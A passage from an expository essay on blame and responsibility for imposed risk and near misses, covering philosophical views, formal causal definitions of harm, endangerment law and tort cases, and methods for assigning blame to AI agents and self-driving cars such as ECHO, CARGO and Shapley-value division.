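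Rowe also argues more generally that a risk is not itself a harm. If a risk is only Beth's degree of belief, it exists in her mind and cannot set back Adam's interests. If it is a fact about the world, it is hard to say when it harms him. Imagine a lottery machine that spins twenty balls and fires a gun at Adam if it draws number 13. Before the machine starts there is no risk, and once a ball has been drawn the outcome is settled, so the harm would have to occur while the balls are spinning. Suppose a perfect predictor tells a guardian of Adam's interests that 13 will not come up. The guardian would pay nothing to stop the machine, which suggests that the spinning does not harm Adam.

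Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that the probability should be the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who knows all the relevant facts that can be known. Like the temperature, this probability is determined by facts outside anyone's mind and can make it unsafe to go for a run. If perfect prediction is possible, the ideal reasoner would know that 13 will not come up. In that case Adam is not at risk, so Rowe's example doesn't show that risks are harmless.

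This answers Rowe but creates a serious problem for near misses. If an ideal reasoner could have predicted that Beth would miss Adam, then Adam was never at risk, and the same is true of every near miss that was predictable in principle. Stefánsson holds that pure risks can be harmful even in a deterministic world, but this requires that even the best possible predictions fall short of certainty. *What's Wrong with Risk* (2019) raises the related objection that accounts based on harm or autonomy cannot explain why pure risks are wrong if the world is deterministic.

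### Wronging without harming

Rowe rejects the harm view but still thinks Beth wrongs Adam. Adam may have a right that she not treat him this way, or she may wrong him by failing to treat him as someone to whom she owes a justification. Neither explanation implies that he is worse off. Perry likewise accepts that an act can violate a right without harming anyone, as when a trespasser crosses a field and leaves no trace.

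According to Placani, the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd argues that it is circular to call a risk of wrongdoing a wrong, because we would have to know what the wrong is before we could say what is being risked. Placani replies that the act of risking and the injury it might cause are two different wrongs. The derivative view avoids the circle but has trouble explaining why Adam in particular can complain. If Beth had driven just as badly across an empty airfield that she believed to be full of people, she would have shown the same disregard for others, but nobody could have complained that she nearly killed them.

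The wronging view also has a problem, because almost everything people do puts somebody at some risk. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* considers two solutions. The first is that only risks above a threshold violate the right. This threshold is the moral counterpart of the acceptable risk level α, so the solution has to deal with small risks that add up. The second is that even small risks infringe the right, but people may impose them if they pay compensation. The philosopher David McCarthy has proposed that people should be liable for the risks they impose, and Handfield and Pisciotta defend this proposal against objections from Perry and Arthur Ripstein in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*

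Despite this problem, the wronging view seems the best of the three. It explains Adam's complaint even if the risk left him no worse off, and it covers reckless drivers as well as people who intend harm. It is also strong enough for the formal accounts of near misses, since none of them implies that the risk made anyone worse off.

### Formal definitions of harm

Two formal definitions of harm, both based on structural causal models, can be applied to Adam. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare how well off a person is with how well off that person would have been if the agent had taken some *default action*. Given what actually happened, the harm is the expected value of

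max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility).

Let Adam's utility be 1 if he lives and 0 if he dies, and let the default action be taking a taxi. Once Beth has missed him, his utility is 1, the highest possible, so the harm is 0.

Before the drive, one can calculate the *expected* harm by averaging over everything that might happen. Suppose that Beth has a .05 chance of killing Adam if she drives and that her taxi would have an independent .01 chance of killing him. The expected harm of driving is the probability that Adam dies if she drives but would have lived if she had taken the taxi. This is .0495, the same as Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame for Alice's drunk drive. The expected benefit is the probability of the reverse, .0095. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility, here −.04. Without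 the minus sign, this is Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's score for Alice.

Expected harm can also distinguish between choices that carry the same risk of death. In an example from Richens and colleagues, half of all untreated patients die of a disease. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. A fifth of patients die either way, but the first treatment causes none of these deaths, while half of the patients killed by the second would have lived without it. The expected harm is therefore 0 for the first treatment and .1 for the second. The two treatments come out the same under a fixed limit on the risk of death or a comparison with the safest option.

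The result depends on the default action. In the earlier medical example, suppose treatment A never kills a patient who would have survived untreated. A's expected harm is then 0 if the default is no treatment, but at least .45 if the default is treatment C. Gladyshev and colleagues faced the same choice between the baseline and the safest option.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default *utility* instead, a level of wellbeing that serves as the standard. An action harms a person if two conditions hold:

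- **H1:** the person's actual utility is below the default;
- **H2:** the action, rather than some alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

The default depends on what people can reasonably expect. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where tips are normal, but not in a country where nobody expects one. Adam gets home unhurt, so his utility is not below any plausible default, and H1 fails. An injury that never happened cannot satisfy H2 either, because H2 uses the modified Halpern-Pearl test.

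Harm in this sense does not require fault. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines and the patient has a very rare, severe reaction to the medicine. Beckers and colleagues count this as harm, although the doctor is not at fault. They argue that the account by Richens and colleagues cannot count it as harm if following the guidelines is the default action, because the doctor then took the default action. Beth's case is the reverse, since she is at fault but does not harm Adam.

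Avoiding a worse outcome doesn't cancel a harm either. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its passenger, Bob. Hitting the other car would have injured him more. They conclude that the car harmed Bob but did not *strictly* harm him, because doing nothing would have left him worse off. Bob claims that he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes that option, the car strictly harmed him.

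In a later paper (2023), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern measure how much harm an action causes and allow for uncertainty about the circumstances. They warn that adding up each person's expected harm can give unacceptable answers.

Neither definition refutes Finkelstein, because under both the modeller decides whether risk is a harm. The utility function of Richens and colleagues can depend on the agent's action as well as its outcome. A modeller who thinks that Adam is worse off whenever someone drives drunk past him can give him a lower utility in that case, and the formula will then yield a harm even though he is unhurt. The definition of Beckers and colleagues can give a similar result if the modeller counts being at risk as part of the outcome.

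### Endangerment and attempts in criminal law

In *Risk, Death and Harm*, Adler (2003) argues that if liability requires harm, then imposing a risk, understood as a relative frequency, should be neither a tort nor a crime. Yet legislators have made many risky acts criminal. Anyone who defends these laws must either hold that imposing a risk is itself a harm or give up the idea that every crime must harm someone.

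Section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute wrote as a model for US states, makes it a misdemeanour to engage recklessly in conduct that "places or may place another person in danger" of death or serious injury. Nobody has to be hurt or even notice, so Shooter would be guilty even if her housemate slept through the whole game. The section also presumes recklessness and danger when someone knowingly points a firearm at another person, whether or not the person pointing it believed it was loaded.

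Under Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, a person commits the offence of dangerous driving if they drive far below the standard of a competent and careful driver, and it would be obvious to such a driver that driving that way was dangerous. The danger can be injury to anyone or serious damage to property. Unlike the American offence, this one doesn't require drivers to have been aware of the risk. A separate and much more serious offence applies if the driving causes a death, so outcome luck still affects the sentence.

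In *Criminalizing Endangerment* (2005), the legal philosopher R. A. Duff draws distinctions that help to decide how far such offences should go. Some offences, such as reckless endangerment, explicitly require a danger. Others prohibit something that is usually dangerous, such as driving with more than a certain amount of alcohol in the blood. This second kind of rule is easier to enforce, but a driver can break it on an empty road without endangering anyone, and the wronging view has trouble justifying a conviction in that case.

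Duff also distinguishes direct dangers from indirect ones, which lead to harm only if somebody makes a further wrong choice. An illegally owned gun, for example, injures nobody until someone fires it. The Dutch legal scholar Jeroen ten Voorde, whom Gladyshev and colleagues cite on endangerment, writes about offences that target such remote harms. The case for punishing people who create indirect dangers is weaker, because they may never intend to take the step that would make the danger direct, and punishing them treats that step as if it were already likely.

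Attempts are different because they depend on what the agent was trying to do. Under section 5.01 of the Model Penal Code, a person attempts a crime such as murder by acting with the purpose of causing the result, or believing that the act will cause it. Someone who has not yet finished acting must have taken a "substantial step" towards the crime. Alice, who neither wanted nor expected a crash, is not guilty of attempting to injure anyone. Beth is guilty of attempted murder when she fires the blank at Adam, although he is in no danger.

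### Why Adam cannot usually sue

Prosecutors could charge Beth for driving drunk, but Adam would probably get nothing from a civil court. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, cite courts and scholars who treat harm as a general requirement of tort law. Finkelstein, for example, wrote that there can be no damages in tort "if no one has been harmed". This difference makes sense on the wronging view, because a prosecutor acts for the public against a wrong, while damages mainly make up for a loss, and Adam has not lost anything.

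The US Supreme Court took a similar approach in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). The credit agency TransUnion had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. It had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. By five votes to four, the Court held that only these 1,853 could seek damages over the false reports. The other 6,332 had faced a risk that a business would see the false information, but this had not happened. The majority compared them to a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely.

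The case was about who may sue in federal court, not about tort law, but its reasoning is close to R1. The majority did let people who still face a serious and imminent risk ask a court for an order to prevent the harm. It also left open whether someone who knows about a risk could sue over the distress it causes. Someone like Adam, who never finds out about the risk, therefore has the weakest claim, even if the danger was extreme.

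Some courts award damages for a lost chance. In the English case *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a hospital failed for five days to diagnose a boy's hip injury, and he was left disabled. The trial judge found a 75% probability that he would have become disabled even with prompt treatment, and awarded him 25% of full damages for the chance he had lost. The House of Lords overturned the award. In *Falcon v. Memorial Hospital* (1990), Michigan's supreme court allowed a claim over the death of a woman who had lost a 37.5% chance of survival. Both cases are about whether negligence caused a harm that did occur, so they don't support a claim by someone who was put at risk but escaped unhurt.

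Claims for medical monitoring come closer to compensating people for a near miss. In *Ayers v. Township of Jackson* (1987), New Jersey's supreme court let residents who had drunk contaminated water recover the cost of regular medical tests before they became ill. It refused to compensate them for the increased risk itself, which nobody could quantify. Other courts are stricter. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), the US Supreme Court refused to award a lump sum for future check-ups to a railway worker who had been exposed to asbestos but had no symptoms.

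The table pairs each legal form with the formal definition it most resembles.

| Legal form | Nearest formal definition | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless endangerment | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness | A court convicts or acquits, and small risks are no offence even if avoiding them costs nothing |
| Dangerous driving | Resp-min with a margin | The comparison is with a competent driver, and the accused need not have known of the risk |
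| Blood alcohol limit | Fixed limit α | Police measure alcohol instead of risk, and having no safe way home is not normally a defence |
| Attempt | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention | The definition has nothing like a substantial step, and intending a result differs from merely believing it will follow |
| Damages for an injury | R1 with a test for causation | Negligence also requires fault |
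| Order to prevent a future harm | De Giacomo and colleagues' anticipated responsibility | The risk must be serious and imminent, not just possible |
| Damages for a lost chance | Beckers's degree of responsibility | Beckers requires the agent to have caused the harm, which these claimants cannot prove |
| Medical monitoring | Resp-up | Claimants recover the cost of tests, not a sum for the risk |

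The case of Beth's blank cartridge shows that a verdict can depend on how risk is defined. Under Gladyshev and colleagues' definitions, she is not responsible for any risk to Adam's life if the model gives his death its true probability of 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure can use the probability she assigned herself, one in six, in which case she is to blame, as she is under the law of attempts.

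## Whose estimate of the risk should count?

Under every probabilistic definition, people who agree about everything that happened can still disagree about how probable the harm was. Beth's blank cartridge is an extreme case. This disagreement matters especially after a near miss, when investigators have no injury to explain and the verdict depends almost entirely on that probability.

An account of blame could use any of four probabilities. The *objective chance* is the probability of the harm given the facts, whether or not anybody knew them. The agent's *own belief* is the probability it assigned to the harm when it chose. The *reasonable estimate* is the one a careful agent in the same position would have reached. An investigator's *later estimate* comes from a model built afterwards, often with evidence the agent never had.

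| Case | Objective chance | Own belief | Reasonable estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beth fires a blank at Adam, thinking it is live | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0, once somebody examines the cartridge |
| Alice drives drunk, sure that she drives as well as ever | .05 | .01 | .05 | depends on the crash data used |
| A car takes the icy lane, unable to tell it from the dry one | .05 | .03 | .03 | .05, once somebody measures the ice |

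Alice's belief is an invented figure. The car's .03 assumes that it thinks either lane equally likely to be the icy one.

### Why the agent's own belief can be the wrong one

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a driver who has several bottles of beer, goes for a drive and runs over a pedestrian. The driver may well have thought an accident unlikely, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't want to use that belief to determine blame. Suppose the driver, Alice, thinks she is as safe driving as she would be in a taxi. Her degree of blameworthiness is then 0 if calculated from her own estimate of the risk and .04 if calculated from the true risk. Drinking also helped produce her belief. If each further drink makes a driver both more dangerous and more confident, a measure based on the driver's belief will assign less blame the more the driver drinks.

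In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's other example, a doctor honestly believes that a medicine has no harmful side effects, and a patient with a heart condition takes it and dies. The literature sent to the doctor warned about this condition, but he was too lazy to read it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge the doctor by the probabilities he would have had if he had read it. But their definition lets the assessor use whichever probabilities he or she considers most appropriate.

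The agent's own belief still matters when it is higher than the reasonable estimate. If the chambered round had been clearly labelled "blank" and Beth hadn't noticed, a careful person would have put the risk at 0, but most people would still blame her for pulling the trigger. One could therefore use the higher of the two estimates, so that an agent can't excuse itself with careless optimism or with luck it knew nothing about. Oddly, this rule also blames somebody who casts a curse and sincerely expects it to kill a neighbour.

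Basing blame on a machine's own belief about the risk would give developers a bad incentive. A self-driving car's "belief" might be a number that its prediction software produces, though some systems produce no such number. If blame depended on that number, a developer whose software underestimated every danger would have the least blameworthy cars.

An assessor who uses objective chance avoids these problems but ignores what the agent could have known. The assessor does not blame Beth, and counts the ice against a car that could not detect it. If the assessor instead uses the car's estimate of .03 for each lane, driving on in either lane is worse than stopping on the shoulder, at .02, so the verdict no longer depends on luck.

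### Knowing that a safe action exists and knowing which one it is

A reasonable estimate depends on what the agent could have found out. The locked safe, which Gladyshev and colleagues use as an example in their 2026 paper, can show how. Suppose that it contains the switch for an overheating boiler and that a clerk stands in front of it. With K for "the clerk knows that" and φ for an explosion, their logic can express two kinds of knowledge:

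- **K ∃d [d](Pr(φ) ≤ α)**: the clerk knows that some action would keep the risk within the limit;
- **∃d K [d](Pr(φ) ≤ α)**: there is a particular action that the clerk knows would do so.

If the lock has 10,000 possible codes and the clerk has never seen the right one, only the first formula is true. The 2026 version of the threshold definition requires the second, so the clerk is not responsible for the risk. (As printed, the definition's last clause repeats the group G where it should have the smaller group H. Taken literally, it would make nobody responsible for anything.)

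Now suppose that the code is in a drawer and the clerk knows it is there. The clerk still doesn't know which code to enter, but could have known after opening the drawer. A formula that looks two steps back can describe this case:

YY ∃d K [d] ∃d′ K [d′](Pr(φ) ≤ α)

In words, two steps ago the clerk knew of an action after which there would be another that the clerk would know to be safe enough. The lazy doctor fits this, because he could have read the warning and then known what to prescribe. The formula doesn't cover a clerk who never wondered whether somebody had written the code down. To blame that clerk, an assessor needs a standard for how much an agent should investigate, which the logic doesn't supply.

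### Hindsight

An investigator who reconstructs a reasonable estimate has to ignore the outcome, which people find hard to do. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of past events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and told some of them how the events ended. Those who were told an ending thought it more probable than those who were not, even when it was false. They were largely unaware of this influence, so they overestimated what they would have known without being told. Kneer and Machery's readers showed a similar effect when they judged the mother whose child drowned.

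After a near miss, hindsight bias could lead people to either overestimate or underestimate the risk. The bias makes whatever happened seem more likely, and in a near miss a danger arose but nobody got hurt. If a boy climbs into a bath and is found playing happily, we should expect people to overestimate the chance that he would climb in and underestimate the chance that he would then drown. The risk of drowning is the product of these two chances, so the first error raises people's estimate of it and the second lowers it.

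Research on near misses suggests that they can lead people to underestimate risk. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later dangers and took more risks. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened had the opposite effect. These results concern the next hazard rather than the one just escaped, so they are only indirect evidence on this question. But they do not support the idea that near misses generally inflate estimates of risk.

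### Judging an action by what was visible at the time

One way to limit hindsight is to hide later events from whoever judges the action. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Of Errors and Echoes* with ECHO, a training method that gives credit or blame to individual tool calls made by a language model, such as calls to a shop's search and payment functions.

In the ECHO example, a customer asks for item A. The agent selects item B, checks whether B is in stock, and continues with B after a tool reveals the mismatch. Selecting B is a new error. Checking the stock is an inherited consequence, for which ECHO assigns no separate blame, because nothing visible at that point showed that the item was wrong. Continuing with B is a missed correction. If the agent later restores item A, that is a successful correction and earns limited credit.

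The judge is another language model, which works in two stages:

1. It reads the whole record and proposes actions to examine.
2. It assesses up to eight actions separately. For each one, it sees only that action, what the agent's context contained beforehand and the descriptions of the available tools.

Two of the eight are normally actions it did not propose, which helps catch errors it overlooked. A tool's output counts as visible only after the call that produced it, and only if it entered the agent's context. To find a missed correction, the judge must also name something specific the agent could have done instead.

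Diao and colleagues trained models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and at each size ECHO scored highest of the methods compared on five of six benchmarks. The margins varied widely. The smaller model scored 76.36 on ToolSandbox against 68.24 for the next best method, while the larger one led by only 0.40 points on τ²-Bench. When they removed ECHO's components one at a time, scores fell most without the restricted assessment. This is good evidence that judging actions by what was visible helps with training, but weaker evidence that the resulting verdicts are fair, because a signal can improve a model without matching what the model deserves.

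Outcomes still affect the size of the penalty. Each new error adds a fixed amount, even if the agent repairs it, plus an amount that depends on the damage. With the published settings, if a task has one requirement and the agent makes one error, the penalty is four times as large when the error ruins the task irreversibly as when it does no confirmed damage. A near miss is therefore blameworthy but less so than a disaster, much as in Cushman's data on blame.

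ECHO would probably be too lenient with an agent like the lazy doctor. An unopened warning is not in the agent's context, so prescribing without reading it is not a visible error unless the instructions required the agent to read it. Skipping an available lookup counts against the agent when something visible already points to a problem.

### Measuring against a safer policy

*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) instead estimates risk with a learned model. It trains automated vehicles to merge onto a motorway among human drivers. It defines a vehicle's responsibility as how much its action raised the risk above what a safer policy would have produced, so a vehicle can be responsible even if no crash occurs.

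For each action a vehicle could take, a generative model produces eight possible futures, each five steps long. A second model predicts how dangerous each future is, based on collisions and on how soon vehicles would collide at their current speeds. The *tail risk* of the action is the average predicted danger of the two worst futures. This measure is more sensitive to rare disasters than an average over all eight futures, although two samples are very few for estimating anything rare.

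The safer reference policy is a modified version of the vehicle's current one. If the current policy chooses action *a* with probability π(*a*), and the action has tail risk ρ(*a*), the reference policy chooses it with a probability proportional to

π(*a*) × exp(−β ρ(*a*)).

With β = 0, the reference policy is the current policy. As β grows, it moves towards the safest available action, and the test becomes more like Resp-min. Teng and colleagues use β = 1. They subtract the reference policy's expected tail risk from that of the actual action and count a negative result as 0. They do this separately for each affected vehicle, so making one driver safer can't compensate for endangering another.

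The reference policy is built from the vehicle's own habits, so a reckless vehicle gets a lenient standard. Suppose braking has a tail risk of 1 and accelerating has a tail risk of 3. If the vehicle normally does each half the time, the reference policy brakes with probability .88 and has an expected risk of 1.24, so accelerating has an excess risk of 1.76. If the vehicle normally accelerates 95% of the time, the reference policy brakes with probability only .28, and the excess risk of accelerating falls to .56. Such a reference may suit a training method that changes a policy gradually, but anyone assigning blame should use one that the agent's habits can't influence.

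CARGO also measures risk using information that the vehicle may lack. The prediction model receives the observations of all the automated vehicles, whereas each vehicle acts on its own state and the states of up to four neighbours within 150 metres. CARGO can therefore hold a vehicle responsible for a danger it could not detect. ECHO is designed to avoid this.

In the densest simulated traffic, CARGO crashed in 4.67% of episodes, compared with 10.67% for the best competing method, and completed the merge in 31.00%, compared with 18.67%. When Teng and colleagues kept the safety mechanism but spread responsibility equally among the vehicles, it crashed in 6.67% of episodes and completed the merge in 13.00%. The individual responsibility scores therefore seem useful for training, but these results don't show whether the scores identify the vehicle that created the risk. Teng and colleagues announce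 a test of this, but their results section doesn't report one. They acknowledge that the method is only as reliable as its learned models, and that generating more futures would not correct a biased model.

### When the agents' behaviour is uncertain

An investigator often doesn't know how the agents usually behave. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study how this uncertainty should affect blame. In their setting, a team performs worse on average than it could have, and each agent gets a share of the blame for the shortfall. The investigator has to use records of past behaviour to estimate each agent's policy, which is the probability that it takes each action in a given situation.

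They propose a requirement called *Blackstone consistency*, which says that an agent should never get more blame just because the investigator is unsure how the agents behave. It is named after the jurist William Blackstone, who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The obvious method is to calculate blame from the best single estimate of everybody's policy, but this violates the requirement. In their simulations, it typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty.

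Their alternative considers every set of policies compatible with the evidence and gives each agent the lowest blame that any of them implies. This never blames an agent too much, but it assigns less blame as uncertainty grows. With some ways of dividing blame, it assigned none even when the uncertainty was small. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that blaming too little can also do harm, since agents may then face no penalty for behaving badly. The method also gives operators a reason to keep poor records, because blame falls when investigators can establish less.

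Because the method measures average performance, it can be used to criticise a dangerous habit that has not yet hurt anyone, but not to determine whether an agent was to blame on a particular occasion. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) notes this limit and analyses specific events instead, so there must again be an event to explain.

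The cautious approach can be extended to a fixed limit, α. An investigator would then hold an agent responsible only if every plausible estimate of the risk was above α.

### One crossing, several verdicts

Even with perfect records, somebody must decide which cases to count. Suppose α is .02 and a delivery robot crosses a road at night, with its lamp on, without waiting for the signal. It gets across safely, and waiting would have carried no risk. Its operator has records of 10,000 crossings made without waiting.

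| Crossings counted | Number | Collisions | Frequency | Responsible at α = .02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 150 | .015 | no |
| At night | 1,000 | 60 | .06 | yes |
| At night, lamp on | 400 | 4 | .01 | no |
| This crossing only | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |

The verdict changes twice across the rows, although the crossing is the same in each. In the last row, the class has been narrowed until it contains only this crossing. Its frequency of harm is 0 because the robot got across safely, and it would have been 1 if the robot had hit someone. Responsibility would then depend on the outcome again, as it does under R1.

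A sensible class is defined by the features that affect the risk and that the robot could detect, which here favours the third row. But narrow classes contain few cases. With 4 collisions in 400 crossings, a 95% confidence interval for the risk runs from about .003 to .025. Because the true risk could be above or below α, the cautious rule would clear the robot, though this would not show that it was safe.

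The time span matters just as much, because small risks add up, as they did over the vehicle's ten steps. If the robot makes three such crossings in an evening, each with an independent risk of .01, every crossing is within the limit, but the total risk for the evening is about .03, which exceeds it. A model's horizon can have a similar effect. CARGO, for example, does not count a danger that first appears in the sixth step.

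Even a difference in units can change whether an agent is responsible. The text of Gladyshev and colleagues' 2026 paper gives the self-driving car's risk at a steady speed as .001%, but their model uses .001, which is a hundred times greater. At α = .0005, the car is responsible only under the model's figure.

### What to record

Some of these disagreements come from missing information, and an operator could prevent them by recording:

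- **what the agent received, and when**, including which tool outputs or sensor readings actually reached the part of the system that chose;
- **the agent's own estimates** for each option it considered, saved before it acted;
- **what it could have consulted but didn't**, such as an unread warning or a test it could have run;
- **similar actions that ended without incident**, because a list of near misses and accidents gives no frequency unless one knows how often nothing happened;
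- **the class of cases and the period to which α applies**, fixed in advance so that nobody can choose them to suit a verdict.

The first and third items matter most for establishing a reasonable estimate, which seems the best default for blame. With this default, overconfidence doesn't reduce an agent's blame, and agents aren't expected to know what they could not have discovered. The objective chance is still the better guide to what to repair, since ice is dangerous whether or not a car can detect it.

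Records can't always show whether correcting an error would have prevented a failure. Diao and colleagues consider a failed task that contains two errors. The record is compatible with either error alone being enough to cause the failure, and also with both being needed. Correcting one error would have saved the task only if both were needed. After a near miss there is no failure to explain, so an investigator who wants to know how close the situation came to failure has to rerun it, in a simulator or under controlled conditions, changing one choice at a time.

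## How blame is divided when several agents create the risk

Rerunning a near miss with one choice changed works well when a single agent created the risk, but when several agents did, the effect of changing one choice depends on what the others do. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of two self-driving cars that approach a junction in the snow and will collide if neither brakes. If car 1 brakes, it still slides into the junction with probability .2, and if car 2 brakes, it does so with probability .6. The cars miss each other if at least one of them stops.

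| Risk of a crash | Car 2 brakes | Car 2 drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 brakes | .12 | .20 |
| Car 1 drives on | .60 | 1 |

If both cars brake, the remaining risk is .2 × .6 = .12, because both have to slide for the harm to happen. Suppose both cars choose not to brake, to save time. Car 1 could have reduced the risk by .8 by braking alone, and car 2 could have reduced it by .4. These reductions add up to 1.2, but the cars could have removed only .88 of the risk together. So if we score each car by the difference it could have made, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do for a single agent, we count some of the risk twice.

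### Which group is responsible

The threshold definition, T1 to T3, assigns responsibility to groups. Car 1 can keep the risk at or below .20 by braking, whatever car 2 does. The lowest limit that car 2 can guarantee alone is .60, and the two cars together can guarantee .12.

| α | Responsible if neither car brakes |
|---|---|
| .60 to just under 1 | car 1 alone, and car 2 alone |
| .20 to just under .60 | car 1 |
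| .12 to just under .20 | the pair |
| below .12 | nobody |

At α = .25 only car 1 is responsible, and at α = .15 only the pair is. At α = .10 even the lowest available risk, .12, is over the limit, so nobody is responsible, although a crash was certain.

At α = .25, the minimality condition, T3, prevents the pair from being held responsible, because car 1 could have kept the risk within the limit on its own. T3 is meant to exclude bystanders, such as a passing cyclist, but here it also excludes car 2, which drove into the junction without braking. If car 1 had worse brakes and slid with probability .3, it could no longer keep the risk within .25 on its own, and the pair would be responsible. Whether car 2 shares responsibility therefore depends on car 1's brakes, which seems hard to justify.

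The definition can also hold a group responsible when it includes a car that did nothing wrong. Suppose that car 1 brakes and car 2 does not, so the risk is .20. This exceeds the threshold of α = .15, and only the pair could have prevented it. The pair is therefore responsible, although car 1 did all it could. Gladyshev and colleagues define responsibility for a group, not for its members, so this result does not strictly imply that car 1 was at fault. But anyone deciding which company to fine needs a way to determine each member's responsibility from the group's.

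### Dividing the avoidable risk

Mu and Najib do this with the Shapley value, a rule that divides a total among agents by their average marginal contribution. The total here is the avoidable risk, 1 − .12 = .88. For any group A, let v(A) be the probability of a crash if the members of A do what they actually did and everyone else does whatever makes a crash least likely. If neither car brakes, then:

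- v(no cars) = .12, because both cars are free to brake;
- v(car 1) = .60, because car 1 drives on and car 2 brakes;
- v(car 2) = .20, because car 2 drives on and car 1 brakes;
- v(both cars) = 1.

Each car's share is the risk it adds when the cars join the group one at a time, averaged over the two possible orders. If car 1 joins first, it raises the risk from .12 to .60, an increase of .48. If it joins after car 2, it raises the risk from .20 to 1, an increase of .80. Its share is therefore .64. Car 2 adds .08 if it joins first and .40 if it joins after car 1, so its share is .24. The two shares sum to .88.

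For n agents, the share of agent i is

sum over all groups J without i of [ |J|! (n − |J| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(J and i) − v(J) ],

where |J| is the number of agents in J. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the members of J come before i.

Car 1 bears more of the blame because braking would have stopped it four times in five, while braking would have stopped car 2 only twice in five. By driving on, car 1 gave up the better chance of preventing a crash. If car 2 could always stop, its share would be .60 and car 1's .40. This fits the idea that responsibility grows with the power to prevent harm. But it also means that if car 2 had no working brakes, its share would be 0, even though somebody sent it out in the snow without them. To capture that fault, the model would have to start earlier, with the decision to set out.

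| What the cars do | Risk | Avoidable risk | Car 1's share | Car 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither brakes | 1 | .88 | .64 | .24 |
| Only car 2 brakes | .60 | .48 | .48 | 0 |
| Only car 1 brakes | .20 | .08 | 0 | .08 |
| Both brake | .12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A car that brakes always gets a share of 0 here. There is also no responsibility gap. If the agents could have lowered the risk, at least one of them has a positive share, because the shares are never negative and always add up to the avoidable risk.

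A car's share still depends partly on what the other car does. Car 2's share for driving on is .08 if car 1 brakes and .24 if it does not. When both drive on, the total is .88. Car 1 would have created .48 of this by driving on alone, and car 2 would have created .08. The remaining .32 arises only when both drive on, and the Shapley value splits it equally, adding .16 to each car's share.

The formula for Mu and Najib's measure contains only probabilities, so it also works for near misses. If only car 2 brakes, car 1's share is .48 whether or not the cars collide. Mu and Najib nevertheless describe the measure as looking back at an outcome, and write that an agent is responsible if the outcome "occurs under this strategy profile" and the agent could have prevented it. This mismatch makes no difference when neither car brakes, since a crash is then certain. Their separate yes-or-no definition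 does not work for near misses, because it requires the actual choices of some group to have made the outcome certain. Under that definition, neither car is responsible if only car 2 brakes.

The measure lacks one of the properties they claim for it, which is that an agent is at least as responsible for a broad outcome as for a narrower outcome included in it, as long as the broad one is avoidable. Suppose a single car can drive on, with a .5 risk of killing someone, or swerve, with a .4 risk of injuring someone and no risk of death. If it drives on, its degree of responsibility is .5 for a death but only .1 for "somebody is injured or killed", because swerving would have reduced the risk of that broader outcome only to .4. As with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, describing the harm more broadly can remove most of an agent's measured responsibility.

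### Beliefs and other people's habits

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, also use the Shapley value, but they apply it to a measure of blame based on beliefs. They first define how blameworthy a group is relative to an epistemic state, which is a probability distribution over causal models of how the outcome might arise. They then use the Shapley value to divide the group's blameworthiness among its members.

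We can compare the two approaches at the junction by ignoring costs and defining a group's blameworthiness as the amount by which it could have lowered the risk. If everyone was sure that neither car would brake, blameworthiness is .80 for car 1, .40 for car 2 and .88 for the pair. Car 1's Shapley share is the average of .80 and .48 (.88 − .40), which is .64, and car 2's is .24, the same as before.

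The shares change if people expected different things of the two cars. Suppose everyone expected car 2 to brake and car 1 to drive on. Car 1 could then have expected to lower the risk by only .48, from .60 to .12, and the shares become .48 for car 1 and .40 for car 2. So a car with a reputation for recklessness gets a smaller share for the same behaviour. It would be better to base the shares on what each agent was entitled to expect of the others than on what the others' habits suggested.

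According to Gladyshev and colleagues, an earlier measure by Mu, Najib and Oren (2025) quantifies passive responsibility with everyone else's actions held fixed. The degree of responsibility is a ratio that compares the probability that the outcome does not occur, given the others' actual actions, with the probability that it does not occur across all possible behaviour. The measure does not divide a fixed total, and Mu and Najib acknowledge that it does not guarantee a fair division.

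### Gaps, diffusion and the order of decisions

At α = .15 the two cars are responsible as a pair, but neither is responsible alone. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, count such cases as a responsibility gap, which they define as the set of outcomes for which no single agent is responsible. They distinguish this from the gap that arises when a machine lacks moral agency. The opposite problem is diffusion, in which several agents are each responsible and can blame one another. This happens at the junction at α = .70, where either car could have kept the risk within the limit by braking.

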